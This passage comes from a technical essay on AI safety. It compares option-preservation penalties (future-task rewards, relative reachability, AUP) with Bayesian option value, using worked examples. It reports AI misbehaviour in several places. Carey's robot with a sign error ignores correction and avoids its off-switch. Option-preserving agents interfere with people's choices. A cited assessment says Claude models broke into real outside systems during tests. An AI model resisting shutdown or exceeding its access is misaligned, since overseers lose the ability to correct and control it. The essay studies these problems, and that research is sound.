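Each shortcut leaves a different error, so each needs a different charge. Write $\hat W$ for the value the planner assigns to waiting and $\hat D$ for the value it assigns to developing now. With a charge $T$, it develops if $\hat D - T > \hat W$. It should develop if $V(1) > V^l(0)$. The two rules agree whatever development pays if

$$T = \big[V^l(0) - \hat W\big] - \big[V(1) - \hat D\big]$$

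The charge is how much the planner undervalues waiting minus how much it undervalues developing. If the planner values developing correctly, the second bracket is zero, and the charge is the true value of waiting minus the planner's estimate of it. The charge is then the full QOV for a non-anticipating planner, zero for a Bayes-adaptive agent, and somewhere in between for a planner that foresees some of its learning.

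Suppose a planner saves computation by storing only three beliefs about the valley: a probability of ¼, ½ or ¾ that the good case holds. Arumugam and Singh study this kind of compression, which trades accuracy for speed. The news will settle the matter, but the planner cannot represent a future belief more certain than ¼ or ¾. It therefore plans as if the news were right only 75% of the time and values waiting at 1.5, as with the unreliable survey earlier. Waiting is actually worth 3, so the right penalty is the missing 1.5.

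| Developing now pays | Right choice | No charge | Charge of 1.5 | Charge of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Wait | Develops (2 against 1.5), loses 1 | Waits (0.5 against 1.5) | Waits (−1 against 1.5) |
| 4 | Develop | Develops (4 against 1.5) | Develops (2.5 against 1.5) | Waits (1 against 1.5), loses 1 |

The full charge mainly changes which mistakes this planner makes. Without a charge, it develops when it should wait if the immediate payoff is between 1.5 and 3. With a charge of 3, it waits when it should develop if the payoff is between 3 and 4.5. The largest possible loss is 1.5 in both cases. In general, that loss equals the difference between the charge and the correct one, so adding a charge reduces it only if the charge is less than twice the correct size.

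The same formula gives the charge for the other planners when developing now pays 2:

| Planner | Value it gives waiting | Value it gives developing | Right charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayes-adaptive | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Average model | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| One sampled model, good case drawn | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| One sampled model, bad case drawn | 0 | −4 | −3 |
| One-step VPI | 4 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Three stored beliefs | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

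No single penalty is right for the planner that samples one model, because it favors developing too much after one draw and too little after the other. It needs better planning, or at least more samples. The VPI planner does need a penalty, because it overvalues developing, even though it does not undervalue waiting.

### Better estimates of what information is worth

One objection is that designers who know $V^l(0)$ need no penalty, as in the economists' case, and those who don't would seem to do better by improving the planner's estimate than by adding a penalty. A good estimate falls to zero when no new information is coming or when it could not change the decision, whereas a fixed penalty stays the same.

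Experiments give this some support. Guez and colleagues compared their tree search with Kolter and Ng's bonus under equal limits on planning time. In a simple problem with two loops, the average total reward was almost equal, at 388 for tree search and 386 for the bonus. In a harder maze, tree search averaged 965 and the bonus 185. Guez and colleagues add that an agent's early behaviour is very sensitive to the exact size of the bonus, and that detailed prior knowledge is hard to express as a bonus. These experiments tested exploration, so they do not show how either method would handle irreversible damage.

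The reply is that better estimates either take too much computation or are short-sighted. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studied agents that can see a reward only by giving up some reward, much as a robot might have to interrupt its owners to ask about a vase. It found that computing the long-run value of an observation is impractical even with slot machines. For two machines and 10,000 pulls, the number of beliefs to consider is on the order of 10,000 to the fourth power.

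Estimating the value of more information by looking one step ahead takes little computation, but the estimate can be wrong. Suppose one machine has paid out on seven of ten pulls and another on five of ten. One more result from either cannot change which has the better record, so the one-step estimate of its value is zero. Ten more results might well change it, so an agent that relies on the one-step estimate stops gathering information too early.

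Krueger and colleagues propose a rule that roughly estimates how many looks it would take to change the agent's choice. The agent looks again only if the total reward given up for those looks is less than a constant times the loss it expects from settling now. In their tests, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it held up better when the reward given up per look varied. Designers have to choose the constant, as they would a penalty weight, although the results were not very sensitive to it.

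So the choice is between approximations, and a penalty can be a reasonable one. It suits an agent that makes many similar decisions too quickly to plan each one in depth. Designers could solve a few small cases exactly, measure how much the planner undervalues waiting, and use that amount as the penalty in the rest. Their estimate can be somewhat wrong, since any penalty below twice the right size reduces the largest loss.

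The method depends on the other cases resembling the ones already solved. Lidayan and colleagues give the example of a driverless taxi with a penalty for unpredictable surroundings. The penalty keeps the taxi away from erratic vehicles before it has had an accident to learn from. But if Times Square were a safe destination, the penalty would still send the taxi on a needless detour around it, because the adverts there keep changing.

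A penalty fitted to one planner also stops being accurate when the planner improves. A penalty of 3 may suit an agent that plans with the average model, but it is twice what it should be if designers replace that agent with one that stores three beliefs. If they later give the agent enough computing power to plan the valley exactly, its plan already accounts for the loss of options, and the entire penalty counts that loss a second time.

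## Whether the penalties measure the same thing as option value

Double counting was exact in the valley because the charge equalled the QOV. Actual penalties instead measure how many states the agent can still reach, or how well it could pursue a list of goals. If those amounts differ from option value, a penalty may do something other than count one loss twice.

The future-task penalty, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2020, comes closest to option value. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna described it as a way to derive measures like relative reachability from the idea that side effects matter because the agent may get other tasks later.

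### The future-task method

The agent has a current task and will then get one more, starting from whatever state it has left the world in. It doesn't know what the next task will be, so the designers supply a probability distribution $F$ over the possibilities. Each future task $i$ asks the agent to reach one goal state, which scores 1, while every other state scores 0. Let $N_i(s)$ be the number of steps that the best policy for task $i$ takes to get there from state $s$. The most the agent can expect from that task is then

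$$V_i^*(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big]$$

and the designers add this auxiliary reward to the ordinary one:

$$r_{\mathrm{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^*(s)$$

The sum averages the optimal values, weighted by the probability of each task. The factor $D(s)$ is 1 if the current task ends in state $s$ and $1-\gamma$ otherwise, because the method treats $\gamma$ as the probability that the current task continues for another step. The weight $\beta$ corresponds to $\lambda$ in other penalties. The term is a bonus for keeping tasks achievable, which has the same effect as a penalty for losing them.

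In their experiments, Krakovna and colleagues made every state an equally likely goal. They argue that such simple goals cover more complex ones, since an agent that has broken neither of two vases can do a task that needs both. In the earlier four-state room, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the average of the $V_i^*$ is 0.9025 if the robot finishes by going around the vase and 0.475 if it goes through it. Smashing the vase therefore lowers the auxiliary reward by $0.4275\beta$.

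An older method, which rewards the agent for being able to return to its starting state, is the special case in which $F$ gives that one task a probability of 1. Once a robot breaks an egg for an omelette, it cannot return to that state, so it loses no further reward by setting the kitchen on fire. The simple penalty for irreversible actions has the same problem. When $F$ includes many possible future tasks, the fire rules out far more of them than the broken egg does.

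Krakovna and colleagues describe $\beta$ as the importance of future tasks relative to the current one, but they set it to the highest value at which the agent still completes its current task. These two values can differ greatly. Suppose the omelette is worth 3, and breaking the egg rules out half of the possible future tasks, each equally likely and worth 1. The expected loss is 0.5, but the robot still makes the omelette at any $\beta$ below 6. With $\beta$ just under that limit, the robot counts every lost option at nearly six times its expected value.

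### An expected value under a hidden prior

The auxiliary reward takes the value of the best plan for each task and then averages over tasks. The economists' value of waiting with learning uses the same order, which makes sense only if the agent finds out which task it has before it must act on it. Turner and colleagues note that the method is approximately a special case of their own model, in which a human reveals the true reward function at some random later time. In this special case, each possible reward function rewards a single state, and all of them are equally likely. The basic future-task reward is therefore an expected value under a prior.

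Suppose the robot's next task will be either to put flowers in the vase or to sweep the floor, with equal probability, and each is worth 1. Someone will announce the task before the robot has to start. Smashing the vase now would gain the robot $g$ on its current task but make the flower task impossible. With the vase whole, the future is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1. With the vase broken, it is worth ½. Ignoring discounting, here is the gain that different agents require:

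| Agent | Smashes the vase if |
|---|---|
| Considers only the current task | $g > 0$ |
| Considers only the current task, plus the auxiliary reward at $\beta = 1$ | $g > 0.5$ |
| Bayes-adaptive, with both future tasks in its model | $g > 0.5$ |
| Bayes-adaptive, plus the auxiliary reward at $\beta = 1$ | $g > 1$ |

The auxiliary reward gives the short-sighted agent exactly the value it was missing. For the Bayes-adaptive agent, which already counts that value, the reward raises the gain needed to justify smashing the vase from ½ to ½(1 + β). If β is above 0.8, that agent refuses to smash the vase for a gain of 0.9 and is 0.4 worse off on average.

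A theorem from economics suggests that many option-preserving rules contain a prior of this kind, even if their designers never wrote one down. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) studied people who choose a set of options now and pick one item from it later. He showed that if someone always likes a set at least as much as any part of it, we can describe their choices as those of a person who is uncertain about their future tastes. An agent that values open options for no stated reason may therefore act as if it had beliefs about its future goals. The theorem doesn't cover AUP, which penalizes gains in ability as well as losses and so can lead an agent to prefer the smaller set.

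Inferring the hidden prior from an agent's choices is harder. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini extended Kreps's analysis to a richer set of choices in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, and showed that these choices determine the set of possible future preferences almost uniquely. But Sadowski (2009) points out in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility* that earlier representations of this kind cannot separate beliefs from tastes. For example, a weight of 0.5 on the flower task could mean a 50% chance of a task worth 1 or a 10% chance of a task worth 5.

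Krakovna said on the AXRP podcast that designers could give more weight to future tasks that are more likely or that matter more to people. Either would be reasonable, but the weight alone doesn't show which reason the designers had. That makes it hard to check whether a penalty duplicates what is already in an agent's prior.

### Where the two amounts differ

The match in the two-task example depends on the robot hearing the task before it commits to an action. Suppose instead that it must commit to fetching either flowers or a broom before anyone says which task they want. Either choice is right half the time, so the robot averages 0.5 with the vase intact. If it has smashed the vase, it can fetch the broom and still average 0.5. Smashing the vase therefore loses nothing, because the robot could not have known when to use it. The auxiliary reward still falls by 0.5 at $\beta = 1$, since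 it is calculated as if the robot will know the task.

The penalty also covers losses that have nothing to do with learning. If the next task were certain to be the flowers, smashing the vase would lose 1. A cost-benefit analyst would include this ordinary loss in the net present value, and QOV would be zero. A Bayes-adaptive agent also counts this loss already.

If all states are equally likely as goals and there is no discounting, crushing a used paper cup that nobody wants incurs the same penalty as smashing the vase, because each puts half of the states out of reach. A correct prior would give no value to an intact cup. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) quotes an earlier remark by Dario Amodei and colleagues that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. The paper defines its own auxiliary reward with an explicit probability distribution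 over value functions, so the designers can leave out outcomes that matter to nobody.

The penalty can even count a gain as a loss when the agent learns through an irreversible act, as with the economists' exploratory oil wells. Suppose the owners have left a sealed envelope that says which task they want. The robot averages 0.5 without reading it and gets 1 after reading it, so opening the envelope is worth 0.5. Opening it also breaks the seal for good. If the robot's states record whether the seal is intact, half of them become unreachable. A Bayes-adaptive robot with the auxiliary reward would leave the envelope shut at any $\beta$ above 1.

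| Irreversible act | Loss in expected value | Loss of auxiliary reward at $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Smashing the vase, task announced in time | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Smashing the vase, no announcement | 0 | 0.5 |
| Crushing a cup that nobody wants | 0 | 0.5 |
| Opening the envelope | −0.5 (a gain) | 0.5 |

The penalty makes a Bayes-adaptive agent count the same loss twice only when the announcement comes in time. In the other cases, the agent's own calculation includes no loss, so the penalty adds a new error.

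### Interference and the baseline

An agent rewarded for keeping its options open has a reason to stop people from closing them. If a person is about to eat a plate of food, every future task that needs the food will soon be impossible, so the agent may take the food away. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. They say an auxiliary reward creates an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward set to zero, some policy collects more auxiliary reward than a baseline policy, such as doing nothing.

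They show how easily this happens in a world with two states. Say that the food is on the plate in one and eaten in the other. If the agent does nothing, the person eats the food, and nobody can bring it back. Write $F_0$ for the probability of a future task that needs the food and $F_1$ for the probability of one that needs the empty plate. The agent does better by keeping the food from the person whenever

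$$F_0 > (1-\gamma)\,F_1$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent interferes if it assigns the food task a probability above one in eleven. Krakovna also warns that such an agent might try to control its surroundings to stop people from eliminating options.

A Bayes-adaptive agent with the same prior would take the food too. The mistake is in the prior, which includes tasks the agent might get but leaves out the person's wish to eat. If the meal is worth 1 to the person, and the agent has an even chance of needing the food for a task worth 1, letting the person eat is worth 0.5 more than taking the food. To correct the prior, designers would have to know about such wishes and include them.

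Krakovna and colleagues use the baseline instead. They imagine a second agent that starts from the state the world would be in if the first had followed the baseline policy all along. Both try to reach the goal of the future task, and the real agent gets the reward only once both have arrived. In a deterministic world (one without chance), the value of task $i$ becomes

$$\min\big(V_i^*(s),\, V_i^*(s')\big)$$

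where $s'$ is the baseline state. The agent gets no credit for being able to do more than it could have done by default. The person would have eaten the food anyway, so the agent gains nothing by taking it. Krakovna and colleagues prove that, without chance, no policy collects more of this reward than the baseline does.

In deterministic worlds, this version gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability. Relative reachability subtracts $\max(V_i^*(s') - V_i^*(s), 0)$ for each state, which equals $V_i^*(s')$ minus the minimum above. The agent's actions don't affect $V_i^*(s')$, so reducing the penalty is the same as raising the minimum. In the four-state room, the averages are 0.9025 for doing nothing, 0.855 for going around and 0.4275 for going through. Going around is therefore 0.0475 below doing nothing and going through is 0.475 below, which match the relative reachability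 penalties calculated earlier.

Taking the minimum also makes the method differ from plain expected value. Turner and colleagues prove that only subtracting the baseline's value leaves their expected-value problem unchanged, because the agent can't affect the amount subtracted. An agent that would take the food without the subtraction would therefore still take it. To prevent interference, the formula has to treat gains and losses differently.

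Naiff and Goel give a general form that makes the difference easy to see:

$$\sum_i w_i\, f\big(V_i(s') - V_i(s)\big)$$

The weights $w_i$ act as the prior. If $f$ leaves its input unchanged, the sum is the expected loss. In relative reachability, $f$ replaces negative values with zero, and in AUP it takes the absolute value. Suppose an action makes a flower task impossible and a carpet task newly possible, each worth 1 with a weight of ½. The expected loss is 0, but relative reachability gives 0.5 and AUP gives 1.

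The baseline can also stop an agent from helping. Suppose the vase is sliding off a shelf, and the robot could catch it for an effort of 0.1. With the two equally likely tasks, catching it is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. But the vase breaks in the baseline world, so an agent that relies on the auxiliary reward gets no credit for saving it and lets it fall. Krakovna and colleagues accept this because the agent did not cause the fall, so the breakage isn't a side effect. An expected-value calculation counts the loss of the vase whatever its cause.

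The baseline doesn't prevent double counting when the agent itself would destroy the option. In the two-task example, both tasks remain possible if the robot does nothing, so taking the minimum has no effect. The Bayes-adaptive robot therefore still requires a gain of more than 1.

Random events cause a further problem. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a person will walk in and knock over the vase. The agent should not stop the person when this happens, and should not break the vase itself when it doesn't. This requires comparing the present with what would have happened this time if the agent had not acted, rather than with an average over possible outcomes. A simulator can replay the same random events, but Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

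### What the method did in gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, where agents earned a reward of 1 for each goal they reached. The sushi world, described earlier, tests for interference, and the box world is the same as Options in the AUP experiments. In the vase world, a vase stands on the shortest path. The other two worlds have two or three boxes, and the agent may get them stuck while collecting coins.

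The table gives the average number of unwanted acts per episode. The exact agents calculated the value of each sampled future task directly, while the approximate ones estimated it with a neural network.

| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes, coins | Three boxes, coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
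| Future tasks, exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, approximate, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, approximate, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reversibility reward protected the vase but not the boxes. Pushing a box aside or collecting a coin makes the starting state unreachable, so the reward gives the agent no further reason to be careful. It did well with the sushi only by an accident of the design, because the agent can't return to the starting state in that world whatever it does.

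The future-task method did better, and the baseline removed nearly all the interference. But even with three boxes, exact calculation needed too much memory, and agents using the neural network got about one box in three stuck. Only the auxiliary reward gave these agents a reason to consider future tasks. The experiments therefore test whether the method can add the value of future tasks when an agent lacks it, but not what happens when the agent has already counted that value.

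### The bucket of water

In these experiments, every state had the same weight. In *Reversible changes*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) argues that a useful penalty has to include some information about what people value. He imagines a robot that must cross a shallow pool with a bucket of water at its edge. The fastest route is to run through the pool, kicking the bucket in on the way. The water in the bucket has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool water.

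When a robot spills a bucket of water, only human preferences determine how much is lost and whether the robot can undo the loss. If people just want a bucket of water, the robot can refill it from a pool. If someone has balanced the salts in the water for an industrial process, restoring them takes a lot of work. If the water comes from the last bath that someone's late husband took, nobody can replace it.

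Armstrong argues against leaving the bucket alone as a precaution, whatever is in it, because almost every action is irreversible by some standard. A robot that avoided everything that might matter greatly to somebody would do nothing. Naiff and Goel repeat a more extreme example, in which an AI's actions slightly unbalance the Earth and shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone would have a trivial impact by comparison.

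In the comments on Armstrong's post, Alexander Turner objected that AUP would make the robot walk around the bucket, because kicking it would change how well the robot could pursue most goals. He thought the aim was to stop an agent from taking power away from people, not to judge every small loss. Another commenter, Michael Cohen, suggested that AUP might not need to know anyone's preferences to assign larger penalties to losses that are harder to reverse. For most goals that need the salt mixture, the loss is roughly what it would take to make the mixture again. This could protect the industrial water but not the bath water, which is impossible to replace even though a copy would be easy to make.

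Krakovna agreed with Armstrong that a penalty can't distinguish the buckets without information about human values, and replied that designers can weight it in two ways. They can lower the weight of the whole penalty when the task matters more, as when the robot is running to put out a fire at the far end of the pool. They can also give more weight to the states or goals that matter to people, perhaps inferring which ones matter from how people have already arranged the world. She thought this would require less information than learning human values in full, and Armstrong agreed.

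Only the weights on particular states or goals can make the penalty differ between buckets. Suppose kicking the bucket lowers the average attainable value by 0.2, whatever the water is for. The robot then kicks it whenever doing so gains more than $0.2\beta$. Changing $\beta$ moves this threshold equally for the bath water and the plain water. The state description matters too, because a robot whose states record only the amount of water would treat all three buckets as replaceable. Krakovna said in 2021 that the description should be as coarse as possible while still capturing the differences that people care about.

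By then she thought that a useful penalty with no information about human values was probably impossible, though she suggested that a separate penalty might still help people see what an agent is trying to avoid. As designers improve the weights, the average in the auxiliary reward comes closer to the expected value of the future under a correct prior. Adding that value helps an agent that considers only its current task, but a Bayes-adaptive agent with the same prior has already included it. For that agent, the auxiliary reward counts the same value twice, and does so more exactly as the weights improve.

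## Whether doubts about the model can be put into the prior

Even an agent that plans perfectly values open options correctly only if its prior is correct. People who favor a penalty expect real priors to be wrong and want the penalty as a safeguard. Bayesians reply that designers who doubt the prior should change it. For a single decision with known alternatives, the two remedies are interchangeable. They differ when the agent can learn from evidence, and when the truth is something nobody thought of.

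### How a wrong prior hides option value

In the original valley, developing gives a reward of 2 immediately and then either +6 or −6 with equal probability. Suppose the agent assigns 90% probability to +6, although the true probability is 50%. It plans exactly and knows that it will learn which case holds before its second decision.

| | By the agent's 90% prior | At the true 50% |
|---|---|---|
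| Develop now | 6.8 | 2 |
| Wait, with learning | 5.4 | 3 |
| Postpone, without learning | 4.8 | 0 |
| QOV | 0.6 | 3 |

The agent develops and averages 2, when waiting would have averaged 3. It counts the value of learning, but it expects bad news only one time in ten, when bad news actually comes half the time. Hearing bad news would save it from a loss of 6, so it values the chance to hear it at 0.1 × 6 = 0.6.

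In this valley, QOV is always 6 times the probability of the less likely case, so overconfidence in either direction reduces it. An agent only 10% sure of the good case also puts QOV at 0.6, but it waits anyway because it expects to lose 2.8 by developing. Overconfidence is dangerous when it favors the irreversible action.

### The Bayesian reply

Suppose the designers suspect the prior but cannot check it. They think that with probability $q$ it is wrong and the true figure is 50%. A penalty on first-period development makes the agent wait if it exceeds 6.8 − 5.4 = 1.4. Waiting gains 1 on average if the prior is wrong and loses 1.4 if it is right, so the penalty is worth having only if

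$$q \times 1 > (1-q)\times 1.4, \qquad \text{that is,} \quad q > \tfrac{7}{12}$$

Designers who think the prior is probably right, or only slightly more likely wrong than right, should let the agent develop.

An agent with no penalty but with the designers' doubts in its prior assigns the good case an overall probability of $p = 0.9 - 0.4q$. Developing is worth $12p - 4$ and waiting is worth $6p$, so the agent waits if $p$ is below ⅔, which happens exactly when $q$ exceeds 7/12.

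The two remedies can also agree for any first-period reward from developing. An agent that believes $\hat p$ when the designers' best estimate is $p$ overvalues developing by $12(\hat p - p)$ and waiting by $6(\hat p - p)$. The right penalty is the difference, $6(\hat p - p)$, which here equals $2.4q$. It is proportional to the designers' suspicion, as in Turner and colleagues' reading of λ, and the factor of 2.4 converts suspicion into units of reward. But designers who can calculate $2.4q$ already know $p$ and could have put it in the prior.

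### What happens when evidence comes in

Suppose the agent manages a long series of valleys that all have the same unknown chance of turning out well. The agent sees how each valley turns out, whether or not it developed that valley. The designers start with $q = 0.8$. In the first valley, an agent with the mixed prior waits, and so does an agent with the 90% prior and a penalty of 1.92.

A good result is 1.8 times as likely if the true figure is 90% as if it is 50%. After two good results, the odds that the original prior was wrong fall from 4:1 to about 1.2:1. That puts $q$ at 0.55, below the threshold, so the agent with the mixed prior develops the third valley immediately. The penalised agent keeps waiting and, if the 90% prior was right, loses an average of 1.4 in every valley until someone removes the penalty.

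That comparison assumes the penalty lapses after the first period of each valley. No permanent penalty would make this agent wait and then use what it learns. With a penalty of $T$ on developing in either period, developing at once is worth $6.8 - T$. For any $T$ up to 6, waiting is worth $5.4 - 0.9T$, since the agent expects to develop later nine times in ten, so developing at once is still worth more. The agent holds back only when $T$ exceeds 6.8, and then it doesn't develop even after good news. It gets 0, less than the 2 it would have averaged without a penalty.

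### When the truth has no probability

The prior has the advantage in that series because the true figure is among the agent's candidates. Suppose instead that the agent considers only two possibilities, that 90% of valleys turn out well or that 70% do, when the true figure is 50%. The probability of one good valley followed by one bad one is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 under the 70% candidate and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 under the 90% candidate, so each such pair multiplies the odds in favor of 70% by 7/3. After 20 pairs, the agent is practically certain of 70%. It then values developing at 4.4 and waiting at 4.2, so it develops every new valley and gets 1 less on average than it would by waiting.

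This illustrates a standard result in statistics. When every candidate is wrong, the posterior generally settles on the one closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of an observation's true probability to the candidate's probability for it. It measures how well a candidate predicts, not how much its errors matter for the decision. If the agent had also considered 60%, it would have settled on that figure and waited.

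A person watching the valleys would notice that far fewer than 70% turn out well, and would look for another explanation. Bayes' rule doesn't include this step, because it only compares the candidate explanations with one another. A penalty can therefore correct the agent's decision here when further evidence can't. Any first-period penalty above 0.2 makes the agent wait when the reward for developing is 2, and a penalty of 1.2 leads to the right decision whatever that reward is.

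### A reward function with the wrong sign

In the off-switch game, a robot that is unsure what people want has a reason to accept correction. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how that reason can disappear when the robot's model has an error. In CIRL, a robot learns a person's wishes while working for that person. In the paper's example, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows which value is correct and tells the robot what to do. In one case out of ten, a programming error flips a sign, and the robot sees +54 instead of −50.

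A robot with the error takes the risky action whatever the human says, because it believes the action is better in both cases. The loss of 50 therefore occurs 5% of the time and lowers the average by 2.5. Even if the human got the maximum of 2 in every other case, the average would be 1.9 − 2.5 = −0.6. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey, because the faulty robot still expects the risky action to be better than stopping.

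Carey then considers a robot with a built-in rule that it must shut down on command. The human can order the safe action first and shutdown second. A working robot takes the safe action and earns 1, and a faulty one stops and earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But the loss returns if the faulty robot can avoid the situation in which the button works. Rewarding shutdown doesn't solve this, because a large reward makes even a working robot shut itself down. If the reward makes the robot indifferent between shutting down and continuing, even the smallest side benefit from avoiding the button brings back the loss.

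The Bayesian can answer that the designers should have included possible sign errors in the robot's prior. The robot assumes that the human gives the right order at least 99% of the time. If it also assigned a 10% chance to a sign error, it would be more than 90% sure of the error after being ordered to take the safe action, and it would obey. This works because someone thought of sign errors. Carey worries that protecting a robot this way would require it to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable.

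Designers could instead have the robot test its own model. Carey discusses a proposal by Milli and colleagues in which the robot obeys for a trial period, checks how well it can predict the human's orders, and defers permanently if it predicts badly. This test fails if the robot cannot tell a good action from a bad one and records both under the same label. The robot then predicts that label perfectly, passes the test, and performs the bad action. If the good action was shutting down, it will ignore every shutdown order.

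An option-preservation penalty could help in Carey's game if the risky action also closed off options. The penalty would have to exceed 54 − 1 = 53 to stop the faulty robot. Every robot would then take the safe action and earn 1, slightly more than the 0.9 from built-in shutdown. But a fixed penalty protects only against errors smaller than the penalty, so one just above 53 would have done nothing if the error had made the risky action look ten times as attractive.

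### Priors that evidence never corrects

An agent can avoid excluding the truth by giving some probability to every possibility. AIXI, a theoretical agent Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, does this for every environment a computer could simulate. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that this is not enough to guarantee good behavior.

"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" shows how to construct, for any computable policy, however foolish, a prior that makes AIXI follow it. The prior gives a weight of ½ to a "hell" environment and $\varepsilon/2$, where $\varepsilon$ is small, to an ordinary mixture of all environments. While the agent follows the policy, the hell environment behaves exactly as the mixture predicts. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and after the agent first departs from the policy, the hell environment gives a reward of 0 forever.

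While the agent follows the policy, both parts of the prior make the same predictions, so its experience never changes their relative weights. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the agent remains about 95% sure that it is in the hell environment and values any departure at less than 0.05, so it keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than 0.05 from doing so. Leike and Hutter call this prior the dogmatic prior.

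Nobody would choose such a prior on purpose, but a less contrived prior can also keep an agent from discovering that it is wrong. Suppose the agent can learn whether a valley is good only by developing it. If it considers one valley at a time and gives each a 20% chance of being good, it expects development to lose 1.6, so it never develops and never learns that half of all valleys are good. It forgoes an average gain of 2 per valley. An option-preservation penalty would only make this agent more reluctant to develop. Leike and Hutter mention an added incentive to explore as a remedy, but exploration is dangerous when the first mistake may be irreversible.

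Current AI systems can also hold on to a starting assumption against the evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had made that false. They tended to discount or misread evidence that their surroundings were real. But mistaken belief was only part of the problem. In the case that concerned Anthropic most, clearer evidence made little difference to the model's behavior until the evidence was unambiguous. The comparison is also loose because these models don't apply Bayes' rule to an explicit prior.

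### Learning people's wishes from a wrong model of behavior

Designers who cannot list people's wishes may hope that the agent will learn them by watching. Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer a reward function from behavior. It requires a model of how people act on their wishes, which we can write as a function $f$ from reward functions to behavior. If people actually behave according to a different function $g$, the learner settles on a reward function $R_h$ that satisfies

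$$f(R_h) = g(R^*)$$

where $R^*$ is what they really want. For example, suppose the vase's owners always walk around it out of habit and would happily throw it away. A robot that assumes people always do what is best for them will conclude that they value the vase, and further observation will not correct it.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed which errors the usual models of human behavior can tolerate. A model that assumes perfectly optimal behavior tolerates none. The Boltzmann model assumes that people choose better actions more often, with a "temperature" that sets how reliably they do so. It can still identify the best policies if people take every action sometimes and the best ones most often. But it can rank all policies correctly only if nothing except the temperature is wrong.

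These results treat an inferred reward function as either right or wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the error on a scale from 0, where the inferred and true reward functions rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. They prove that a slightly wrong discount factor, or a slightly wrong model of how actions affect the world, can lead to an error of about 0.5 or more, at which point the two functions have almost nothing in common.

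We can see why from the terms that Lidayan and colleagues showed to be harmless. Adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to a reward function, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state, does not change how a person with discount factor $\gamma$ behaves, so the learner cannot tell from that behavior whether the term is there. If the learner uses a discount factor of 0.91 and the person's is 0.90, the term no longer cancels and leaves an error of $0.01\,\Phi(s')$. This error can be any size because $\Phi$ can. If $\Phi(s')$ is 1,000, the error is 10, as much as the vase is worth to owners who want it.

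These theorems concern the worst case, and typical errors may be much smaller. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible reward functions might remove the bad cases, provided the true function isn't excluded. They also suggest combining inverse reinforcement learning with methods designed for rewards that may be wrong, and cite the penalties of Krakovna et al. and Turner et al. as examples. On this view, an agent should have a penalty as well as try to learn what people want.

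### Pessimism with a mentor

An agent can also use its prior more cautiously. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent that selects world-models in order of posterior probability, starting with the most probable, until they cover more than a fraction $\beta$ of its belief. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across those models. It can also let a mentor choose the next action, and does so more often when it thinks the mentor might do much better.

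A valley agent that is 90% sure of the good case keeps only that case when $\beta = 0.85$, so it develops. When $\beta = 0.95$, it keeps both cases. The worst result of developing is then 2 − 6 = −4 and the worst result of waiting is 0, so it waits and uses the news. This protects it from its overconfidence, but it will now wait whenever the first-period payoff is below 6, whereas at the true probability of 50% it should wait only when the payoff is below 3.

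The main theorem concerns any event $E$ that has not yet happened and that the agent's models are complex enough to recognise. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time, unless the mentor chose the action, is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true world-model $\mu$. The definition of $c_E$ uses a variant of the true world in which the reward is zero forever once $E$ has happened. $c_E$ is the prior probability of that variant divided by $w(\mu)$, so the whole denominator is the variant's prior probability. If that probability is one in a thousand, a 99% guarantee requires a $\beta$ of 0.99999.

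The proof uses nearly the same device as the dogmatic prior. Until $E$ happens, the variant and the truth make the same predictions, so no evidence can favor one over the other. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps considering the variant and either avoids causing $E$ or asks the mentor. The designers don't have to describe $E$ or even to have thought of it.

Pessimism alone could leave the agent stuck, so it has a mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability of asking the mentor for help falls to zero. This remedy comes closest to putting unknown dangers into the prior, but the guarantee holds only if the true world-model is among the agent's candidates and the mentor does not cause the disaster. The first condition is almost harmless if the candidates include every environment that a computer could simulate,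 but then nobody can do the calculation in practice. Cohen and Hutter offer no practical algorithm for a powerful version of the agent.

### Doubting the stated reward

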